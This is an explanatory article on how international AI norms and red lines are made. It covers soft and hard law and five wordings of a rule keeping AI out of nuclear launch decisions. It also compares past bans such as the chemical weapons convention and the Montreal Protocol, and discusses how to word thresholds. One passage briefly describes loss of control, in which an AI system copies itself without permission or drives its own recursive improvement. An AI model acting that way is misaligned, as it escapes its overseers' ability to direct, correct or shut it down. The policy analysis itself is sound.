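# How international norms and red lines for AI are made

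## What is a red line for AI, and who draws it?

International norms for artificial intelligence (AI) are shared expectations about how governments, companies and other bodies ought to build and use AI systems. A norm need not be a law. For example, scientists expect one another not to invent data, whether or not a statute forbids it. A red line is stricter. It prohibits a use of AI, a capability or an outcome that the people drawing the line consider unacceptable under any circumstances. No single authority governs AI worldwide, so red lines appear in government declarations, company policies, engineering specifications, national laws and occasionally treaties, which differ greatly in how binding they are.

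The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), an appeal to governments, use the term "red line" for limits on both how people use AI and how AI systems behave. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the AI policy website of the OECD, a forum of mostly wealthy states, illustrates the difference with surveillance. In its example, a ban on the use forbids anyone to deploy software to track people in public but leaves the software able to do it, whereas a ban on the behaviour requires a system that will not track people even when its owner asks it to.

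A threshold is a stated level of capability, risk or computing power at which a duty or a halt takes effect. Crossing one may be lawful. As Jackson, Raman and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, to assess risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and to publish their plans for reducing them. Such figures are rare, and most thresholds rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in making a biological weapon, which Jackson and colleagues think identify the right danger but are too vague to enforce consistently.

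### The dangers

The Global Call's organisers held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six dangers came up at every one. That is some evidence of agreement, though the same campaign convened all the workshops.

CBRN uplift is help from an AI system that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to obtain. The fear is mostly about people who have the intent but lack the expertise. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It might happen if a system copies itself without permission, or through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable while human involvement shrinks. Offensive cyber capability is the ability of an AI system to find and exploit software flaws, such as those in a power grid, faster than defenders can repair them.

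The other three dangers on the list are lethal autonomous weapons, which kill without meaningful human control; mass manipulation, in which a system more persuasive than any human expert targets a whole electorate at once; and harm to children, such as sexual abuse imagery and chatbots that manipulate minors. Many lists add mass surveillance and social scoring, which rates citizens by their conduct.

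These dangers call for different kinds of rule. A court can punish someone who makes abuse imagery, which may deter others. The OECD essay argues that fines and prison terms cannot do the same for an irreversible loss of control, so a developer would have to show before release that its system will stay within the line. However, Jackson and colleagues stress that a capability is a source of risk, not the harm itself. The effect of a model's skill at finding software flaws depends on who uses it, against which target, and how well that target is defended.

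### How strong is a rule?

Hard law consists of legally binding rules, such as treaties and statutes. Soft law consists of written commitments that are not legally binding, such as declarations, principles and codes. Many lawyers use only this two-way distinction. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) gave political scientists a more detailed classification, with three measures that can vary independently.

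Obligation is how binding a rule is. When states bind themselves legally, an injured state can bring a claim, demand reparation and take proportionate countermeasures. A government that breaks the rule has to defend itself in terms of the text and its exceptions, and can't simply argue that the rule no longer suited it. Drafters can weaken obligation inside a binding text, for example by asking states to "endeavour" to do something, making the duty depend on national circumstances, or adding an escape clause.

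Precision is how exactly a rule specifies the conduct it requires or forbids. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is more precise than "do not drive recklessly." Vagueness does little harm where courts can build up case law. Few such courts exist internationally, and Abbott and colleagues point out that the actors a vague norm is supposed to govern usually end up interpreting it themselves.

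Delegation is the extent to which a third party interprets, applies and enforces the rule. At the lowest level, the parties bargain among themselves. Higher levels involve mediation, then binding arbitration, and finally courts whose judgments are binding. Delegation also covers administrative work, such as monitoring compliance and publishing the results. *The Concept of International Delegation* notes that high precision, another of the three measures, may indicate low delegation, presumably because a detailed text leaves the third party less to decide.

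Abbott and colleagues rated familiar arrangements on all three:

| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Original European competition rules | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
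| Agenda 21, a UN plan for sustainable development (1992) | Low | High | Moderate |
| Technical standards | Low | High | Low |
| Group of Seven (G7) | Low | Low | Low |

A technical standard is an agreed specification of how something is to be built, managed or tested, and a standards body usually writes it. Firms often follow one without any legal duty because they expect everybody else to follow it too. (Lawyers also use "standard" for a deliberately general rule like the one on reckless driving, which is nearly the opposite.)

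The ratings do not measure how demanding a rule is or whether anyone obeys it. Abbott and colleagues left both out so that researchers could ask whether stronger legal form improves compliance instead of assuming it does. A precise rule does not necessarily restrain people more than a vague one. For example, drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55.

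Some legal scholars hold that a text either is law or is not, with no degrees in between. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, reply that this is how it looks to a judge, who must rule on a finished text. Negotiators are still writing the text and can tighten or loosen it on every measure. Most red lines for AI are still at the negotiating stage, so the graded view is more useful here.

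### Why governments often start with soft law

A binding, precise and policed agreement attaches greater consequences to breaking a promise, which makes the promise more credible, and it provides somewhere to take disputes that the drafters did not foresee. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two of the scholars behind the three measures, argued in 2000 that states nonetheless often prefer something softer. As Shaffer and Pollack summarise the case, soft law is easier to negotiate and intrudes less on sovereignty. It is also easier to revise as knowledge improves, and it is open to companies and campaign groups, which cannot sign treaties. States may promise more in a soft text because they need not worry about a court holding them to it. They sometimes intend it as a step towards a treaty, but it can also suit them better than a treaty would.

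This reasoning supports both soft and hard law for AI. The technology changes quickly and experts disagree about its risks, which favours soft law. But the same literature finds that states turn to hard law where cooperation would bring large benefits and where cheating is tempting and would harm the others. Those conditions fairly describe a ban on a militarily useful capability.

Non-binding texts, or soft law, do not reliably become binding over time. Abbott and colleagues observe that non-binding declarations can shape expectations and grow into customary law, the unwritten law that arises from what states do out of a sense of legal duty. Shaffer and Pollack found that soft and hard law tend to build on each other when powerful states agree. When those states disagree, each may promote soft law in whichever forum favours it, to undermine rules it dislikes. A growing number of AI declarations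 could therefore be a sign of either convergence or rivalry.

### Who can do what

Scientists supply the evidence for a red line. They test what models can do and judge whether a proposed limit can be measured. They cannot compel anyone to act on the results, and on some points the results are not settled. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for developers to model serious risks by "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues gathered 22 experts to discuss the matter and report no consensus on what those methods are.

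The companies that develop AI models decide what to train, what to release and whom to cut off, and they can act on a decision the same day. Several have published a frontier safety framework, a policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards or a halt. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, development of a model with critical hacking ability halts until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But a company cannot bind its competitors, and it can rewrite its own policy.

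Only states make law, and they hold most of the means of coercion (Ku and Diehl, *International Law*, 2009). But governments also buy AI for their own armies and police, so some of the rules they write would restrain themselves. National laws also have limited reach over developers abroad. This problem is most serious for middle powers, the states and blocs that have influence over AI rules but host no developer of frontier models.

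International organisations convene governments, collect information, draft texts and monitor conduct. Ku and Diehl note that United Nations resolutions are generally not binding, though they can serve as evidence of customary law. The UN Security Council can impose measures on states, as it did with weapons inspections in Iraq, but the United States and China, home to the leading AI developers, can each veto them. Private bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization write technical standards, which governments may adopt or ignore.

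Campaigners put demands on the agenda and sometimes help draft the resulting rules. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* is the advocacy group Encode's own account of working with congressional committee offices on a provision about AI and nuclear weapons, which Congress still had to pass.

### One rule in five forms

The provision that Encode worked on is one of several attempts to state the principle that AI must not decide to launch nuclear weapons.

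> Human beings, and never AI, decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Seven nuclear-armed states have made statements to roughly this effect, the United States and China jointly in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. A principle gives critics a public standard, and adopting one requires little of governments. The word "decide" is the problem, because a launch order comes at the end of a long process involving many linked systems, as the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains, and in some scenarios the whole process may shrink to minutes. If software sifts the radar warnings, rates the threat and ranks the responses, and a president with four minutes left approves the top one, any government could still claim to have kept the principle.

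The usual explanation, "a human in the loop", helps only if people use the phrase strictly. Under a 2012 Pentagon definition, a person is in the loop when a weapon needs that person to select and authorise its targets. When a person is "on the loop", the machine acts unless the person steps in to stop it. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports US officers as insisting that humans will always be in "or at least on" the loop, and also that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons. Under the Pentagon's definition, those two assurances are hard to reconcile.

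A company policy might read:

> We will not supply our models for any system that authorises or carries out a nuclear launch, and we will cut off a customer that builds one.

This version adds an actor that can refuse in practice. But it covers only one firm's products, lasts only as long as the firm wants it to, and would not affect an army with its own models.

A technical standard leaves refusal aside and turns "decide" into things that an inspector can examine:

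> The launch channel shall accept an order only after two authorised officers have each confirmed it by hand, on equipment that runs no AI software. The system shall log every AI recommendation that the officers saw. Testers shall try once a year to pass a machine-generated order through the channel.

US senators have moved some way towards this level of detail. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the annual defence bill would require military AI and autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include a means of stopping them and a fail-safe return to manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Such requirements can be tested, but they can also be met without any real human judgment, for example by two officers who confirm by hand whatever the screen recommends.

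A statute adds legal duty and control over money:

> No official may use AI to make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and no agency may spend public funds on a system that does so.

A statute can be weak. Congress has already enacted a provision on the subject, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. It declares a policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring positive human actions in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Although the provision is law, it is closer to an exhortation because it contains no prohibition and no penalty.

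Other drafts go further. The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*, a now-defunct 2023 bill, would have cut off federal funds for launches by autonomous systems. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office describes an outright ban, on the grounds that the choice belongs to the commander in chief alone. The Senate committee's draft categorically bans AI from making the launch decision, but does not categorically ban using AI for nuclear targeting. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), only the committee had approved that draft on the Senate side as of mid-October 2026.

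Statutes can also define their terms. A bill from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) treats nuclear command and control as a field of "high-consequence" AI use, but lets the defence secretary designate which uses count. This is not delegation to a third party in Abbott and colleagues' sense, because the department being regulated would decide part of the regulation's scope.

No national statute gives one nuclear power a claim against another. For that the rule has to become a treaty article:

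> Each Party undertakes never to allow an AI system to authorise the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon. Each Party shall admit inspectors under the procedures in the Annex. A Party may withdraw on notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

The first sentence makes the promise reciprocal, so a breach by one party entitles the others to a legal remedy. It would still need definitions, which would be hard to negotiate. Russia, for example, has opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define it. The withdrawal clause follows the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, whose wording most later arms control agreements repeat. Each state judges for itself whether the conditions for withdrawal are met.

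The sentence about inspectors provides for verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. States would probably resist this sentence most, because it would require them to open some of their most secret systems to outsiders. They could remove it and still have a binding treaty. The 1963 treaty was binding and quite precise, though it delegated almost no legal authority to anyone. But other countries can detect the traces of a nuclear test from a distance, and they have no similar way to detect a line of software in a command bunker.

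## How did earlier bans on technologies come about?

States usually compete in military technology without agreed limits. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, call arms control "the exception rather than the rule". But most governments have renounced poison gas and blinding lasers, nearly all have stopped making the chemicals that did the most damage to the ozone layer, and in the 1970s biologists paused some of their own experiments. Political scientists have tried to explain how such limits arise and why some last.

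### The norm life cycle

The best-known explanation comes from Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, who in 1998 described a "life cycle" with three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation.

A norm emerges when people called norm entrepreneurs try to convince governments that an accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the suffering at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. His group had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs usually need an organisation and the support of some governments. Those governments then usually write the norm into international rules, which define what counts as a violation.

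Once enough governments have adopted the norm, others follow quickly in a cascade, even where nobody at home is demanding it. Finnemore and Sikkink think the motives at this stage are largely social: governments want others to see them as legitimate, they want to fit in with their peers, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. Early adopters and campaigners exploit these motives with praise, criticism and sometimes sanctions. Many norms never reach the last stage, internalisation, when a norm is so familiar that hardly anyone debates it.

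Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a norm rarely begins to spread rapidly before about a third of all states have adopted it. Women's suffrage took from 1848 until 1930 to gain acceptance in twenty states, roughly a third of those then existing, but some 48 more accepted it in the next twenty years. Support for a ban on landmines reached 60 states, again about a third, in May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

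The estimate describes past cases, and the paper acknowledges that it cannot explain why tipping happens or predict where it will. The paper also stresses that some states matter more than others. It calls a state "critical" if the norm can't achieve its purpose without that state. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they produced landmines. By that definition, the United States and China are critical to any limit on frontier AI, and sixty other governments could not make up for their absence.

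### Experts and local actors

Governments often can't judge a technical problem themselves. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on knowledge and power, calls the experts who advise them an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, tests of valid knowledge, and a policy goal. These experts gain influence when officials don't understand a problem and ask them what is happening and what to do about it. Some of the experts end up in government posts, where their views become routine. Haas adds that the distribution of power between states still heavily affects how far states follow the experts.

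An epistemic community can include people who aren't scientists, although Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most research has looked only at scientists. A chart based on Haas's work, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland alongside Richard Benedick, a US State Department official. AI safety researchers only partly fit the definition. Many share a policy goal, but Jackson and colleagues found that they lack agreed methods for modelling AI risk, and shared ways of judging whether claims are valid help make a community persuasive.

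Both theories are mostly about the people who spread ideas, and *How Ideas Spread* (Acharya, 2004) objects that they neglect the people who receive them. Local leaders often change a foreign norm to fit what they already believe, which Acharya calls localisation. In the 1990s the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) considered two imported ideas. One was "common security", a European idea from the Cold War that Asian advocates had recast as "cooperative security". It led ASEAN to hold formal security talks and take a central role in a new forum for the wider region. The other idea, which would have let members get involved in one another's internal problems, clashed with ASEAN's rule of non-interference and produced only weak policy instruments.

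Acharya's two cases concern regional diplomacy, but the point probably applies to technology too. If governments change a norm when they adopt it, counting the adopters can overstate how much they agree. Two states could both endorse "human control" of AI and mean different things by it.

### Eight cases

The cases below differ in legal form, from an unwritten restraint to treaties with inspectors.

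| Limit | Who led | What it covers | Checks | Who stayed out | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar conference (1975) | US molecular biologists | The riskiest experiments with recombinant DNA | Conditions on US research grants | Private firms had no formal duty | Yes; US officials later relaxed the rules |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Britain and the United States | Developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons | No inspectors; complaints go to the UN Security Council | Israel | No: the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
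| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | The United States and the Soviet Union, then Russia | Developing, making, holding and using chemical weapons | Declarations and international inspectors | Egypt, Israel, North Korea | Mostly; Syria used gas after joining |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | The United States, Nordic states and UN officials | Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), later other ozone-depleting chemicals | National reports, trade limits, air sampling | Nobody today; China and India joined in the early 1990s | Yes, with some cheating |
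| Blinding laser protocol (1995) | Sweden and the Red Cross | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind permanently | None | No major military power | Yes |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Campaign groups and Canada | Using, making, holding and transferring antipersonnel mines | States' annual reports; campaigners' own monitoring | United States, Russia, China, India | Largely, until five members gave notice in 2025 |
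| UN cloning declaration (2005) | Costa Rica and the United States | All human cloning incompatible with human dignity; not binding | None | 34 states voted against, including Britain and China | No confirmed cloned baby; embryo research continued |
| Nuclear taboo (since 1945) | No single leader | Using nuclear weapons in war; unwritten | A detonation is unmistakable | Nuclear powers keep their arsenals | Yes |

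**Asilomar.** Recombinant DNA techniques let biologists join genetic material from different organisms, and some feared creating a dangerous microbe by accident. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, a US National Academy of Sciences committee led by Paul Berg recommended in April 1974 that scientists suspend the most dangerous experiments, that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up an advisory committee, and that researchers hold an international conference. All three recommendations were carried out.

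The Asilomar conference met in California on 24–27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues write in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* that its task was to review the science and discuss how to handle the hazards. The participants had good reason to want the work to resume. In their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, they acknowledged that the techniques had no practical application yet but expected them to become very useful. They replaced the pause with safety precautions that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments, and they left a few experiments off limits.

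The Asilomar conference took place about seven months after the public call for a pause, which makes this the fastest of the eight cases. The field was small, and many of the researchers depended on NIH money. Asilomar did not restrain the Soviet Union, which was then setting up a secret organisation to apply the same science to weapons.

**Biological and chemical weapons.** The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of the three governments that kept its official documents, but it also ran a secret biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, the organisation behind it, presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not acknowledge the programme until 1992.

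The convention permits work on dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes such as vaccines, so a weapons laboratory can look much like a legitimate one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats this as a close parallel to AI and warns that military AI agreements may bring little security without credible verification.

The Chemical Weapons Convention came two decades later and does have inspectors. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* credits the treaty's verification body with overseeing the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of weapons, all of the declared stockpiles. That total covers only what members declared, and Syria, which joined in 2013, kept part of its programme hidden. The treaty also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none did in its first 25 years.

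The norm against gas is much older than the treaty. Acharya cites research showing that campaigners built the norm on the existing prohibition of poison, a tactic scholars call grafting. Scharre and Lamberth trace that prohibition to ancient times and find it in many cultures.

In 1974 scientists first linked CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, to the loss of ozone in the atmosphere. The chemical industry disputed the science for about a decade. Then in 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, backed international limits. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that many observers thought DuPont was counting on its lead in developing replacements. The company had spent about $70 million on them in the late 1970s and committed more than $75 million in 1988 and 1989 combined.

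The 1987 protocol limited CFCs without banning them. Governments tightened it repeatedly up to 1995 as substitutes reached the market, and Falkner argues that the companies' technical decisions largely determined the pace. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) gives more credit to the atmospheric scientists and their allies in government, who supplied the evidence and helped states and firms draft their policies. The two accounts are compatible, since the scientists gave governments a reason to act and the substitutes made it affordable to do so.

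The same treaty worked less well for methyl bromide, a fumigant farmers use on soil. Wealthy countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, but the rules allowed exemptions for "critical" uses, and the United States obtained large ones for strawberry growers and others who said they had no adequate alternative. Some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed to phase down only in 2016, according to Duke University's timeline.

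The blinding laser protocol is unusual because governments adopted it before any army had used the weapon widely. They gave up little, since armies may still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind temporarily and have much of the same battlefield effect. Scharre and Lamberth write that it is not obvious why a laser that blinds is worse than a weapon that kills, but the prohibition has lasted.

Landmines were already in wide use when the Mine Ban Treaty was drafted. The treaty appears to forbid them under any circumstances, but its drafters put complicated exceptions into the definitions. For example, it covers antipersonnel mines but not mines meant for vehicles. Of the earlier bans, this one best fits the norm life cycle, with energetic campaigners, a tipping point and a rapid cascade of adoption. However, the largest military powers never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and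 Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made mines look valuable again. Even a norm that most states appear to have internalised can therefore lose support when the threat changes.

The treaty allows withdrawal on six months' notice, unless the departing state is at war. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compared the exit terms of several other agreements, including the Montreal Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention. Those terms mainly regulate how a single state can leave, and none sets out conditions for ending the whole agreement.

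**Cloning.** In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning human babies, a practice almost no government defended. Costa Rica, the United States and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research. They could not agree on a treaty, and in March 2005 the UN General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain voted against it and continued to license research cloning. In 2013 a laboratory in Oregon made stem cells from cloned human embryos, although the United States had voted for the declaration.

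The 84 votes came from about 44 percent of UN members, which is above Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold for a norm cascade, but no cascade followed. This does not refute their estimate, because voting for a non-binding text is a weak form of adoption. The outcome does suggest that supporters of a broad prohibition can lose the chance at a narrower one that nearly everyone would have accepted.

**The nuclear taboo.** No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation, the usual explanation, cannot fully account for this, because the United States also fought in Korea, Vietnam and the Persian Gulf without using nuclear weapons against opponents that had none. She attributes part of this restraint to a taboo, a shared sense that using the weapons first would be abhorrent, which shaped officials' own views and made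 them fear public condemnation. The taboo's effect is hard to separate from that of practical considerations, such as a shortage of suitable targets. The taboo on using nuclear weapons does not extend to possessing them. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the failure of nuclear disarmament to the weapons' unique military value.

### Conditions that recur

Scharre and Lamberth compared successful and failed attempts to limit weapons since ancient times and grouped the explanations into how much states want a limit and whether it is feasible. How much states want a limit depends on the weapon's military value and how horrible or destabilising it seems. Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, whose earlier work they build on, both judged that a weapon's effectiveness is probably the most important factor, since states rarely give up a weapon that does something nothing else can do.

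A weapon can be banned even if it is militarily useful. Gas forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and shoot, yet armies have mostly renounced it. Most had other ways to win and expected an enemy to retaliate with gas. Scharre and Lamberth consider this fear of retaliation more important than the law. Germany killed with gas on a vast scale in the Second World War, but never used it against a power able to retaliate in kind.

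Clear boundaries also help, because a rule like "no gas" is easy to understand and observe. In the early twentieth century governments tried to permit submarines and bombers while restricting what they could attack, but those rules collapsed in wartime. A line that is too narrow can be evaded. An 1899 declaration banned gas-filled projectiles, so in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters. For new technologies, Scharre and Lamberth recommend defining the line by a weapon's purpose, as the laser protocol does, because technical details are likely to change.

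Researchers disagree about whether arms agreements need inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a review of nuclear, chemical and biological agreements and export controls, concludes that verification is essential. But *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that only two major non-nuclear arms agreements since 1945 required it, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a since-abandoned treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Scharre and Lamberth argue that states need some way to see what their rivals are doing, but that this may not involve inspectors. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspections, perhaps because its members could watch one another building battleships. These cases suggest that inspection matters most when a state could gain a great deal by cheating and could hide it, as with biological weapons.

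Limits are easier to agree on when few states need to take part. The United States and the Soviet Union managed to follow very complicated rules on missiles, partly because only two states were involved and the rules applied in peacetime.

Scharre and Lamberth find that legal status has "little to no bearing" on whether a ban succeeds. States have broken binding treaties in wartime and have kept informal bargains. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists neutron bombs and debris-causing anti-satellite weapons among the weapons that states have restrained without a formal agreement. This does not show that treaties are useless, because governments may save them for the cases where the temptation to cheat is greatest. Treaties would then fail fairly often even if they helped.

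### Does the record apply to AI?

One objection is that campaigners pick the successes. The Global Call's organisers cite the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can cooperate, but don't mention the Soviet programme. They also say the cloning declaration "established a crucial global norm", but leave out the divided vote. Acharya observes that researchers on norms also often sought out cases of fundamental change and neglected those in which nothing happened.

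The remedy is to study failed bans too, as Scharre and Lamberth did, and their conditions do help to separate the failures from the successes. But the reasoning is still partly circular, because analysts who judge a weapon's military value already know whether states gave it up, and may rate it lower if they did. The conditions are therefore more useful as a checklist than for predicting whether a ban will succeed.

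A more serious objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and finds it harder to control on most of them. Weapons programmes could be partly separated from civilian industry, but Dasdan argues that the same AI models serve both military and civilian purposes, so limiting military AI would also mean giving up economic growth. Dasdan adds that gas carries a stigma and has conventional substitutes, whereas leading in AI brings prestige and AI has no substitute. These are one author's qualitative judgements, but the point about economic value is hard to dismiss.

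Scharre and Lamberth accept that a ban on all AI would be about as workable as a ban on industrialisation would have been in the nineteenth century, but they argue that governments never needed to ban industrialisation. Governments instead tried to restrict particular products of it, such as exploding bullets and poison gas, and sometimes succeeded. Attempts to limit submarines and aircraft failed because of how armies and navies used them, not because they were hard to define. The Chemical Weapons Convention likewise permits the chemical industry, because whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon under the treaty depends largely on its intended purpose.

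This answer works well where the red line concerns a use, such as launching nuclear weapons. It is weaker where the line concerns a capability, since the same training may teach a model to design both pathogens and vaccines, and weaker still for a general halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite the blinding laser protocol as a precedent for banning a new technology. But armies hardly wanted blinding lasers, while the United States and China are both racing to build the technology that the proposed agreement would deny them.

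*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports two further criticisms of proposals to copy nuclear inspection for AI: private actors play a prominent role, and the technology changes faster than institutions can respond. The best reply to the first criticism is the Montreal Protocol, which restricted CFCs even though private companies made them. Falkner notes that governments never seriously considered developing the substitutes themselves. Once DuPont, the largest producer, expected to profit from regulation, industry opposition broke down. But DuPont had another product to sell to the same customers. An AI company that agreed not to build a more capable model would have no obvious replacement for it, although a company selling safer systems might welcome rules that its competitors would struggle to meet.

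Asilomar shows that a small community can act within months, and the Montreal Protocol shows that governments can start with a modest agreement and strengthen it as the science and technology develop. Comprehensive treaties have taken much longer. The Chemical Weapons Convention came 78 years after large-scale gas warfare began in 1915, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after nuclear weapons were first used. Dasdan suspects that the equivalent period for AI will be shorter, but calls this a conjecture. Dasdan points out that in both cases governments had already seen the weapons used and could learn from it. An irreversible loss of control over AI would not give them that opportunity.

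## How can a red line be worded so that a breach is recognisable?

A rule such as "no gas" works partly because soldiers on both sides can tell when someone has broken it. Few proposed limits on AI have breaches that are so easy to recognise. For example, almost everyone agrees that AI should stay under human control, but two honest inspectors could examine the same system and disagree about whether it is under human control. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) adopts a useful standard for wording, which is that different evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on a model.

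### Use, capability or outcome

A use-based prohibition covers what people do with an AI system, a capability-based prohibition covers what the system is able to do, and an outcome-based prohibition covers the harm that results. For biological weapons, the three might read:

- Nobody may use an AI system to help make a biological weapon.
- No developer may release a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon.
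- No AI system may contribute to a biological attack.

A ban on use leaves legitimate users alone, and criminal law already works this way. But a breach becomes visible only after someone has misused the system, often in private. Breaches of a ban on outcomes are the most visible, and such a ban covers routes to disaster that the drafters did not foresee. However, it takes effect after people have died, and investigators may struggle to prove that AI played a part. Jackson and colleagues note that the usual databases of software flaws do not record AI's contribution even where other sources confirm it.

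Testers can look for a capability before release, while the developer can still hold the model back. This matters most for open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

The drawback of a capability ban is that it denies a model to vaccine researchers as well as terrorists. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines guarantees that a state could offer its adversaries about its AI systems, adds that dangerous capabilities may emerge as by-products of general progress. Developers who never set out to build them would then have to find and suppress them to comply. The alternative is to guarantee a model's propensities, so that it would refuse to use a dangerous capability even if its operator asked. But the paper calls reliable refusal an unsolved technical problem. Perhaps for such reasons, the twenty jurisdictions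 in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) have 90 prohibitions on uses, against 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes.

### Three kinds of threshold

Models acquire most skills gradually, so a capability ban needs a threshold. Policymakers can base the threshold on the computing power used in training, on measured capability, or on estimated risk.

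Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers know roughly what it will be before they start, so regulators can act early. As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act presumed that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations posed "systemic risk", and a US executive order, since rescinded, used a compute threshold too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* favours compute because outsiders can verify it, but would confine such limits to military systems, since applying them to general-purpose models remains contentious.

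Compute is a poor measure of danger, though. Raman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers made simple changes to a model for discovering medicines. In under six hours, it generated 40,000 toxic molecules, including some that it predicted to be more toxic than known chemical weapons. Such a specialised model needs far less compute than a frontier model. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, can also add dangerous skills with little compute. Compute therefore works best as a first filter to identify models that need closer testing.

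A risk threshold addresses the danger directly. Risk is usually the probability of an event multiplied by its severity, so a one-in-10,000 annual chance of a million deaths counts as 100 expected deaths a year. This lets regulators compare AI with other hazards and account for safeguards. But nobody knows the probabilities of rare disasters. Raman and colleagues cite a contested estimate that laboratory accidents could cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years and kill up to 80 million people. At 80 million deaths per pandemic, that is about 6,000 to 143,000 expected deaths a year. A limit of 50,000 could therefore permit or forbid the research, depending on which figure in that range is used.

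With a capability threshold, testers can measure what a model can do without estimating how many terrorists will use it. Most company frameworks rely on such thresholds. But whoever sets the threshold is still making a judgement about risk, and making it less openly. A test of one model can also miss what it could do with others. For example, a model that knows how to make a weapon becomes more dangerous when it works with another that is good at planning.

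Each measure has a serious fault, so Raman and colleagues recommend using several together. A regulator could use compute to decide which models to test, capability to decide which ones to stop, and risk estimates to decide how strict the capability threshold should be.

### What the 2025 report recommends

Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed research on AI risk, company policies and methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They discussed their work with people from companies, universities, governments and civil society at a roundtable in November 2024 and an online workshop that December. The feedback persuaded them to consider slower harms, such as discrimination and job losses, as well as the misuse of dangerous capabilities. They want thresholds that are "good, not perfect", and they offer regulators a template but do not set the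 red lines themselves.

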